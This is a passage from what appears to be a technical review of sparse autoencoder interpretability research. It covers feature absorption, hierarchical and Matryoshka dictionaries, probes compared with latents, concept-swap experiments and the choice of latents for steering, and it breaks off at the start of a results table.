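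A more selective penalty could depend on when latents are active. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiply the cosine between two latents by the average product of their activations. If two latents are never active together, the result is zero, however similar their directions. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, this measure fell from its peak during training while overlap across the whole dictionary rose, so training had reduced overlap mainly where latents were active together.

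This measure would protect month latents that are active one at a time but would miss absorption, because the mammal and dog latents in the combined dictionary are never active together either. Conditional orthogonality avoids this problem, but it requires knowing which latents are parents and which are children.

Korznikov and colleagues found that descriptions of OrtSAE latents predicted the latents' activity about as well as descriptions of BatchTopK latents did. The overlap penalty is therefore unlikely to have damaged many latents, but the result is an average over 1,000 random latents, which would hardly change if twelve latents for months had disappeared.

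## What happens when the dictionary is larger or hierarchical

If a search for "mammal" returns only partial matches because the dictionary has no general latent, a wider dictionary should eventually include one. But a wider dictionary may divide the concept further if sparse training has already divided it. The design or training loss of a hierarchical dictionary instead favours solutions in which the parent latent stays active alongside its children.

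### New latents and refined latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines what a dictionary gains as it grows. The researchers trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They then used a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one:

1. Add one latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error.
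2. If the error falls, count the latent as novel, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked.
3. If the error rises, count it as a reconstruction latent. The smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, and the stitched dictionary now includes it twice. Swap the latent for its closest counterparts instead.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers compared decoder directions instead. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

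One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", which the smallest dictionary represented poorly. The latent's nearest neighbours in that dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where the latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

Swapping reconstruction latents, by contrast, almost always reduced the number of active latents, because the larger dictionary represents the same content more sparsely. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single older latent. Others had high cosine similarity with several older latents, which suggests that they combine those latents. Both groups also appeared in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, but only with the threshold lowered to 0.4.

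Stitching can misclassify a missing parent. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the directions *mammal* + *dog*, *mammal* + *cat* and *mammal* + *whale*, and the larger one also has *mammal*. The new latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the old ones, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. Measuring the error gives the same classification, because the three old latents already supply part of *mammal* on general text about mammals, and adding the new latent at full strength raises the error from 0.25 to 0.75. The method is therefore better at finding missing narrow concepts than missing broad ones.

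### Latents that combine other latents

The same researchers tested whether latents break down into smaller parts. In their example, which resembles Olah's coloured shapes, a dictionary with nine latents instead of six can have one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. This makes it sparser, but it no longer has a latent for "blue".

To look for latents that combine simpler concepts, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared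 with 20% for random guessing.

The parts found by splitting the large dictionary's latents closely resembled the latents in a smaller ordinary dictionary, about as large as the set of parts. Replacing each part with the most similar latent from that dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to combine things that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

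However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A shared part also need not be a separate feature of the model, since the directions for dogs and cats would be similar anyway if the co-occurrence account is right.

The researchers conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. But they varied only the width. As the dictionary grew 32-fold, from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, the average number active on each input stayed between 42 and 44. Their results therefore show the effect of enlarging a dictionary while the number of latents it can use on each input stays about the same.

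### How extra width fills gaps and divides concepts

An additional latent can represent a missing feature or change how the dictionary represents features it already covers, and training favours whichever lowers the loss more. In Till's example, with λ = 0.2, a latent for a combination of features lowered the loss more only if the combination occurred at least 7.6 times as often as the missing feature occurred alone.

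When a small dictionary grows, most of the new latents represent common features it lacked. With further growth, the features still missing become rarer, and latents for combinations of common features become more useful by comparison. The same increase in width can therefore both add a latent for whales and split the one for mammals.

Without the L1 penalty, the outcome depends on how many latents can be active at once. If a TopK rule allows enough of them, separate latents for "red" and "square" already reconstruct a red square exactly, so adding a latent for the combination does not improve the reconstruction.

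### The theory of atomic features

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an ICML 2026 abstract, gives a more optimistic view of large dictionaries. It reports that as dictionaries grow, they recover a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop a theory of this kind, with proofs and detailed experiments, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

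One proof applies when every activation vector is a sum of at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed set of M, and the strengths of the features vary freely. It shows that no other dictionary of the same size can then reproduce all the vectors exactly with K latents at a time. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K latents on some inputs.

Varying strengths make combined latents inexact. Suppose a text contains *mammal* at strength 0.5 and *dog* at strength 1. The separate dictionary, with one latent for each direction, reconstructs it exactly with two latents. To do the same, the combined dictionary would have to activate *mammal* + *dog* and subtract half of *mammal*. Activations cannot be negative, so its smallest possible error is 0.125. If two latents may be active, this difference in error favors the separate dictionary during training. If only one may be active, the separate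 dictionary loses *mammal* and has an error of 0.25, so the combined one is better.

When there are more atoms than latents, the main theorem guarantees that a dictionary with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms after the m-th most common. This guarantee is weak, and dictionaries recovered far more atoms than this in simulations. For example, if the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i² and the constant is 1, a dictionary with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 362 atoms.

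The first version of the theorem requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. This excludes "mammal" and "dog", because every dog is a mammal. A second version covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A sufficiently wide dictionary then has one latent that is active whenever the parent is present, and one for each child. But the theorem also requires the right number of active latents, so it does not apply to a dictionary that is too sparse.

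### Stable features across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the two largest.

About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents persisted, meaning that they had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. For dictionaries with 32,768 latents, 49% and 39% of the directions persisted. The most frequently active latents were the most likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

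They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Any two shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, the share never exceeded 15%. The training text affects the dictionary but does not determine most of it.

The researchers used hierarchies based on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the biological classification of species. For each category, they looked for the single latent with the highest F1. At every level, one of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average F1. The species test is the closest to the "mammal" example, because mammals are a biological class and classes are one of its levels. Wider dictionaries did better on classes and on the narrower groups inside them.

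The largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents. Some of these pairs formed chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

### A parent latent that disappears and returns

In one of the spelling examples, a parent is lost as the dictionary grows, then recovered. The table gives the recall of the best latent for "begins with a" on words with four different beginnings.

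| Latents in the dictionary | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The smallest dictionary has a broad latent for the letter "a". A dictionary of 2,048 latents has separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains part of the direction for "a". The broad latent now misses most words with those beginnings but still covers all the "ah" words, which have no latent of their own. In the largest dictionary, the broad latent and the narrower ones are active together.

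Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about three related features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has room for only one latent for these features, it learns mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent covers every pet. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately.

But k also changed, so width alone does not explain the results in the table. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This would reconcile their results with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

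The table also shows a weakness in measuring stability by cosine similarity. With 2,048 latents, the broad latent still pointed almost entirely in the direction for "a", so it would count as stable even though its recall on "ab" had fallen to 0.24. The stability figures based on activations, which are lower, are more relevant to whether a search finds the concept.

Raising k also has limits. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on a small language model, Pythia-70M, using three random seeds for each k. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs.

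| k | Share of latents that were stable |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At k = 256, half the number of dimensions in the activation vectors (512), only about a fifth of the latents were active often enough to study, and 16% of those were stable. A dictionary can evidently be too sparse to keep parents active or not sparse enough to give repeatable latents.

Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models, and they suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the sparse autoencoders discussed so far for GPT-2 and Gemma work on one token at a time, so the right k could be quite different for each.

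### Matryoshka dictionaries

Researchers have also tried to protect broad latents directly. Matryoshka dictionaries take their name from Russian nesting dolls and come in two versions.

The first version nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Grandien and colleagues, for example, used a dictionary with 6,144 latents in which the first 96 had to reconstruct the input by themselves, as did the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all these sizes. The first few latents cannot rely on later ones, so they have to cover common, broad content.

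In the four-direction example, suppose the first group contains only the mammal latent. In the combined dictionary, this latent is inactive on dog, cat and whale texts, so the first group's error is 2 on each. In the separate dictionary, the latent is active on these texts and the error is 1. Averaged over the four kinds of text, the extra term is 0.75 lower for the separate dictionary. This exceeds the combined dictionary's advantage under the L1 penalty, which was only 0.08.

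The first group would do even better if its latent also included about a quarter of *dog*, *cat* and *whale*, so this method may replace some absorption with feature hedging. Even so, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

The second version nests levels of sparsity. All 6,144 latents are available from the start, but the model has to reconstruct its input from only the 64 most active, then from the top 128, 256 and so on. Grandien and colleagues give the strictest level the largest weight in the loss. A parent latent that falls outside the top 64 can still reduce the error at a looser level, so keeping its score positive can lower the loss.

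### Dictionaries with explicit parents and children

Matryoshka training does not specify which latents are parents of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built this into the H-SAE, or hierarchical sparse autoencoder. Each top-level latent has its own small sparse autoencoder with 16 or 64 child latents. For each active parent, the model adds two vectors to the reconstruction:

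parent's activation × parent's direction + best child's activation × child's direction

Only the child with the highest score can contribute, and only if its parent is among the 32 active top-level latents. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues found, in which a child's vector contains its parent's. The loss includes a smaller term for the error of the top level alone, so that parents have to be useful by themselves.

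In the running example, "mammal" would be a parent and "dog", "cat" and "whale" its children. Text about dogs would activate the "mammal" and "dog" latents, but only "mammal" would count towards the top-level limit. Turning off "mammal" to free a place under that limit would also turn off "dog".

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. With the same number of top-level latents, it reconstructed the vectors better than a TopK dictionary. It also had less absorption on the first-letter task, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. In one example, a parent latent for marriage had child latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

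The hierarchical dictionary also used somewhat fewer separate latents for the same content in different languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in one set but not the other, compared with 9.8 for the TopK dictionary. The reductions were similar for the other language pairs. One concept can therefore match separate latents for different languages as well as for different subcategories.

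*Tree SAE* also lets a child latent activate only when its parent does, but it can have more than two levels. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the first level has to reconstruct the input by itself, the first two levels have to reconstruct it together, and so on. During training, the method moves inactive children to parents that are often active or have large errors, so the hierarchy can adapt to the data.

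Some researchers argue that activity alone does not show that one latent is the parent of another. In one dictionary, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Judged only by activity, the political latent looked like a child of the time latent. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, was active on about 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents.

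They therefore added a second condition, that parent and child must both align with the child concept's direction, which they estimated with a linear probe. In the direct comparison, both had to be among the five latents most closely aligned with the probe. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAE found considerably more pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit dictionaries. Its absorption was about as low as that of the Matryoshka dictionaries, while matching pursuit had more absorption than ordinary TopK.

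The strict structure left many latents permanently inactive, and some pairs still failed the second condition. Like the H-SAE, it also allows each child only one parent. A whale latent under "mammal" could not also belong to "marine animal", so the dictionary would either need a second whale latent or leave one parent incomplete.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Before comparing designs, Grandien and colleagues set out what a good hierarchy of latents should look like. Applied to "mammal" and "dog", their seven requirements are:

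| Requirement | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent matches a concept that people understand |
| Abstractness | The mammal latent is more general than the dog latent |
| Sibling similarity | The dog, cat and whale latents have something in common |
| Activation implication | The mammal latent is active whenever the dog latent is |
| Activation dominance | The mammal latent is usually at least as strong as the dog latent |
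| Frequent refinement | When the mammal latent is active, one of its children often is too |
| Conditional correlation | When a child latent is more active, the mammal latent tends to be more active too |

The first three concern what the latents mean, and the other four concern how they behave on each input. A dictionary can pass one group and fail the other. For example, the combined dictionary has a general mammal latent and sensible child latents, but the mammal latent does not activate on any dog text.

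Grandien and colleagues compared six designs: ordinary TopK, both Matryoshka versions, the H-SAE, matching pursuit and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity weights to separate groups of latents. They trained each on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that processes images as well as text. Each dictionary had about 6,144 latents. The H-SAE has a fixed hierarchy. For the other designs, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, with stronger activations counting more.

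### Mostly two levels

For CLIP, the hierarchies had the following sizes:

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most designs produced hierarchies with little beyond two levels, parents and children. Only nested sparsity produced many latents at deeper levels. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy for CLIP, probably because it subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so similar latents are rarely active together.

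About a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK dictionary already belonged to a hierarchy. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to one another. But children were seldom active when their parents were, and the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent.

Nested widths improved the activation patterns, but most latents in that hierarchy were abstract, and parents and children did not clearly differ in generality. Low absorption is less impressive if a dictionary has few specific latents that could absorb general features.

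The H-SAE's design guarantees that child features activate only with their parents, but many of the children had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. Muchane and colleagues' better results came from text and from dictionaries with thousands of parents. The image version had only 361 parents, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

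The best examples came from nested sparsity. One parent feature responded to birds and had children for various kinds of bird, including one for chickens, which had its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also had a child for angels, probably because of their wings. Another parent, labelled "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and the captions use the same word. Someone searching for a "swimming pool" feature might reject this parent as too broad, even though it reflects how CLIP groups its inputs.

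Nested sparsity also produced many near-duplicates. In the CLIP dictionary, about 1,700 latents overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that both were active on more than half of the images that activated either one. So a deeper hierarchy may add the missing parent but still leave several latents matching the same concept.

### Soft absorption

The 90% rule excludes pairs in which the child usually keeps the parent from activating. Even among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues found that the parent was often weakly active when the child was strongly active, which they call soft absorption.

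The earlier formula for partial absorption shows how it can arise. Let the mammal latent's encoder direction be *mammal* − 0.5 *dog*, and let the dog latent's decoder direction be *dog* + 0.5 *mammal*. The text always contains *mammal* at strength 1, while the strength of *dog* varies:

| Strength of *dog* | Mammal latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

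The mammal latent is always active, but its activation falls as the text becomes more clearly about a dog, even though the text is still just as much about a mammal.

Every design that produced a hierarchy for CLIP had many families in which the parent's activation fell as its children's rose. Soft absorption could cause this, but so could the content of the images. For example, a close-up of an egg may give strong evidence for "egg" and only weak evidence for "chicken". Grandien and colleagues therefore require a parent to be stronger than its child on average, not on every image.

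The main differences between designs were similar for all three image models. Grandien and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulties come mainly from how researchers train the dictionaries. They suggest that a dictionary with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### When a missing latent is the cause

An incomplete dictionary is a convincing explanation when a search for a narrow concept finds no close match. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no latent close to "make sure" and reconstructed text with that phrase badly, but the next size up had one. A search for "tapir" could fail for the same reason, and a wider dictionary might fix it.

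The evidence is weaker for broad concepts. The dictionary with 2,048 latents had a latent for "begins with a" whose direction was nearly right, but it did not activate on most words that had a more specific latent. The dictionary with 512 latents covered the letter better, so a shortage of latents cannot be the whole explanation. Increasing k removed the problem without adding latents.

Dictionary size can still matter, because a dictionary with room for only three latents in the mammal family cannot represent the parent and all three children separately, whatever its k. Extra width makes a separate parent possible, but training will keep it active on dog text only if the sparsity constraint allows two active latents there, or if the loss preserves the parent in some other way.

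Varying width and k independently separates the two causes. If the "mammal" latent in a dictionary of fixed width begins to activate on dogs, cats and whales as k rises, the dictionary already had a latent for the concept. If no latent activates on all three at any reasonable k, but one appears when the dictionary grows, the smaller dictionary lacked a latent for the concept.

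## Whether the model itself uses one direction for a broad concept

Varying a dictionary's width and k can show what the dictionary lacks, but not whether the model has a single "mammal" direction. If it does, a linear probe should be able to find that direction, and changing the activations along it should change the model's inferences about every mammal. Probing alone isn't enough, because a probe can detect a category that the model never uses.

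Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for dogs, cats and whales but no *mammal* direction, and text about anything else has a value of zero on all three. A probe that adds the three values identifies mammal text perfectly, yet later layers may use only the *dog* value to infer that the animal has fur. Removing the probe's direction from the model's representation of dog text changes the coordinates from (1, 0, 0) to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The probe's score falls to zero, but two thirds of the *dog* value remains, so the model may draw the same inferences as before.

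A better test is to try the probe on a mammal that was not in its training data, such as a tapir. If tapirs have a fourth direction, perpendicular to those of the three kinds in the training data, the probe scores zero on them. If all four kinds share a *mammal* direction, the probe should also classify tapirs as mammals, and replacing *mammal* with *bird* should change the model's inferences about tapirs.

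### Linear probes compared with latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes on latents in 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players or front-page headlines. The latent-based probes used a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and took the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. The researchers then tested whether adding these probes would help someone who already chose among five standard methods by validation score.

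Latent-based probes were selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. They did not meaningfully improve results when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than ordinary probes when labels were noisy. Overall, they beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they could use latents from the whole text instead of only the last token, but fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues mention more favourable results by Gallifant and colleagues, who used all the latents at once, but point out that the competing probes there read only a single token.

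A latent's match to a concept can be narrower than it looks. One of their latents detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all.

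A probe's advantage over a single latent is unsurprising because, as *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) points out, a probe learns from labels and can combine every dimension of the activation vector. In the paper's model of particle-detector data, a probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' checks for the same task. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model stores it as one unit.

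Groups of latents can close much of the gap between single latents and linear probes. In the chess experiment that Shi and colleagues review, single latents scored 0.48 and linear probes scored 0.98. Another method selected all the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property and predicted the property whenever any of them was active. This method scored 0.85.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust probes. On an untrained model, a probe scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because this is partly predictable from the move number and the notation. A "mammal" probe could similarly rely on words such as "fur" or "zoo", so it needs testing on texts without such clues.

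### Dictionaries with random directions

A large dictionary has so many latents that some will match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by freezing or constraining parts of a sparse autoencoder during training. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another let them move but kept their cosine with those values at 0.8 or higher. A third froze the encoder directions instead.

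The restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests for Gemma 2 2B. On how well descriptions predict when latents are active, they scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On classifying a concept with one latent, they scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. On RAVEL, they scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. RAVEL tests edits to the model, for example whether an edit can make it place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French.

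However, the restriction to a cosine of 0.8 is loose. A latent that starts perpendicular to *mammal* can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent affected spelling with a cosine of only 0.12 to the letter probe, so a latent can still learn a lot about *mammal* under this restriction.

Freezing the decoder completely is a stricter test, and its results were mixed. With an L0 of 225, the frozen dictionary matched the trained one at classifying a concept with one latent, scoring 0.70. But this test uses only the latents' activations, which come from a trained encoder. On RAVEL, where the decoder directions matter, the frozen dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained one 0.72 to 0.74. Shi and colleagues also report that a frozen decoder did markedly worse at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, and that the trained dictionaries'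 lead in classification grew to between 3.0% and 7.9% when the classifier could use five latents.

These results weaken the case for accepting a good "mammal" score without further checks, but not the case for learned directions in general. A researcher who finds three latents that together match "mammal" can repeat the search in a frozen dictionary of the same size. If the frozen dictionary also has three such latents, the original match is only weak evidence about the model.

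### Changing an animal's parent category

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* comes closest to testing whether a parent concept has its own direction. It covers five subject areas, including biological classification, with chains such as panther, Carnivora, mammal. The method estimates a map from small changes in the model's activation at the child's name to the resulting changes in its later activation at the parent's name. Running this map backwards gives one direction for each parent. The researchers fitted the map on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others.

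They first checked whether the correct parent's direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. Then they subtracted that direction, added the direction of another parent and checked whether the model now considered the new parent more likely than the old one. The results for organisms were:

| Model | Correct parent read | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
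| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

The results for Qwen3 14B show most clearly that a model may not use a direction from which a concept can be read. The parent concept could be read from its activations about as well as from those of Qwen3 8B, but changing the activations along the same kind of direction rarely changed the answer. The model may use the information in some other form.

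Across all five areas, 56% of edits to Llama 3.1 8B worked with the new method's directions, compared with 0.14% with random directions of the same length. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier identified the correct parent in 55% of cases, compared with 75% for the new method, and 35% of edits with them worked.

The criterion for success is fairly lenient, because the new parent only has to beat the old one. In a related test with several answer choices, the new parent came first in 31% to 38% of cases, up from about 1% before the edit. The edits also caused Llama 3.1 8B to give wrong answers to 21% of the questions about a third, unrelated parent that it had previously answered correctly.

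Some edits at one level of the hierarchy also change the model's answers at higher levels. If a model treats Tokyo as part of France instead of Japan, it should also place the city in Western Europe and in Europe. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the direction for the country switched the model's answer to the expected country in 30% of such cases, the expected region in 56% and the expected continent in 63%. When the old and new countries shared a region and continent, the model kept those answers 85% of the time. This is evidence that the levels are connected inside the model, but it does not show that the model works through them one by one.

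The method worked best when it kept about 150 to 250 dimensions of the map. All the parent concepts in a subject area share those dimensions, and each one, such as "mammal", still has a single direction.

The study's evidence on "mammal" is limited because its mammal direction applies to groups such as Carnivora, not directly to panthers or dogs. In one example, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed the cetaceans among the fish. The study also measures only which label the model outputs, not whether moving an animal from "mammal" to "bird" makes the model predict that the animal lays eggs.

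### Passing a property from a category to its members

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied inferences of this kind with invented properties. For example, they told a model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. Because the word has no meaning, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about birds and robins.

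Depending on the model and the set of word pairs, 79% to 90% of answers agreed with category membership. But the four models were also more likely to extend a property when the two concepts were similar. This tendency correlated with similarity scores based on human judgments at 0.59 to 0.68.

The researchers then trained a method to find a subspace of the activations that controls the answer. If the subspace's content from a prompt about birds and robins replaces its content in a prompt about birds and orchids, the answer should change from no to yes. At the best location in each model, between 80% and 85% of such replacements had the expected effect on the word pairs chosen with the human-based scores.

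Accuracy fell to between 63% and 67% on harder pairs, where the members were unlike their category and the non-members resembled it. For example, bees score as similar to birds but are not birds. With similarity scores based on how people use words instead, accuracy fell only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations mix category membership with similarity. A change that affects inferences about dogs could therefore fail to affect inferences about whales, which are less typical mammals.

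The subspace represents the relation "is a kind of", not the category "mammal". The same subspace is supposed to capture this relation for cars and vehicles as well as for dogs and mammals. The experiment therefore shows that models use category knowledge, but not that they have a direction for each category.

A model does not need a single direction for a broad concept, even to make inferences that closely follow categories. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things with made-up names, arranged them in a hierarchy and continued training language models on sentences about the things' properties. The sentences never named the categories, but things in the same category had more properties in common.

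When the training text gave one of the eight a new property, the models extended it more readily to its nearest relative than to the others. This difference disappeared when the text contained no shared properties. After training, the researchers could reconstruct the whole hierarchy by grouping similar activation vectors from OLMo 2 1B. But they did not intervene on a category direction, and the models might extend properties this way just because related things have similar vectors, which would fit Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence account.

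### Concept swaps with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's 2026 report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* directly tests whether changing one concept changes the inferences that depend on it. Its method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. The direction is based on how small changes in the activations affect, on average, the probability that the model will produce the word at that point or later in the text. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how far the activation extends along each concept's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

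In one example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the right new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A single swap can also affect several inferences. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's direction was only weakly present before the swap.

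The researchers also compared these directions with a probe for the unstated concept. They split the probe's direction into a combination of up to 25 word directions, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer correctly in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the word-direction part fixed. A latent could therefore have a high cosine similarity with a "mammal" probe and still miss the part that most affects the model's answers.

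Whether a direction matters also depends on the task. With a Spanish passage, replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language the model named and its example of a famous author, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. Similarly, swapping out the "mammal" direction could change the model's answer to a question about a whale without changing how it continues a story about one.

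The standard version of the lens covers only single-token concepts, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. More importantly for "mammal", the swaps exchange members of the same category, such as two animals or two countries, not the categories themselves.

None of these studies directly tests a parent concept. Such a test would replace the "mammal" direction with the "bird" direction inside the model as it reads texts about dogs, bats and whales that never name the category, then ask how the animal feeds its young and whether it lays eggs. If the model uses one direction for "mammal", these answers should change for every mammal, including kinds not used to estimate the direction, while answers about where the animal lives should stay the same. The evidence so far supports usable directions for some category labels and some individual concepts, but not one direction behind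 all inferences about mammals.

### Choosing a detector

A linear probe is usually the best choice for detecting texts about mammals when labelled examples are available. The examples should include unusual mammals and non-mammals that resemble them. The test set should include kinds of animal, and ideally languages, that were not used in training.

A union of latents is useful when labels are scarce or when it matters which kind of mammal triggered the detector, but false alarms add up as the union grows. For example, assume that 1% of texts are about mammals and that each latent is wrongly active on 0.1% of the other texts, independently of the other latents. A union of three latents that catches every mammal text then has a precision of about 0.77. With 40 latents, precision falls to about 0.20. The precision of each latent therefore matters more in a larger union. A probe on the chosen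 latents can help by giving less weight to the less reliable ones.

A single latent can sometimes be more accurate than an ordinary probe when the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical sentences in a dataset where many labels seemed to be mistaken. On the mislabeled sentences, it was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on those labels. However, the ordinary probe could also help find such errors.

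### Choosing latents for steering

Steering means changing the activations so that the model writes more, or less, about a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the latents that best recognise a concept are rarely the best for producing it. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most and calculated two scores:

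- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent which are also on this list.
- The output score measures how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises when the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In Gemma 2, high input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers. One latent with an input score of 0.82 responded to words such as "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another latent, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write fluently about hair.

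Arad and colleagues then kept only latents with high output scores and tested them on AxBench, a standard comparison of steering methods. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows, with higher scores being better:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
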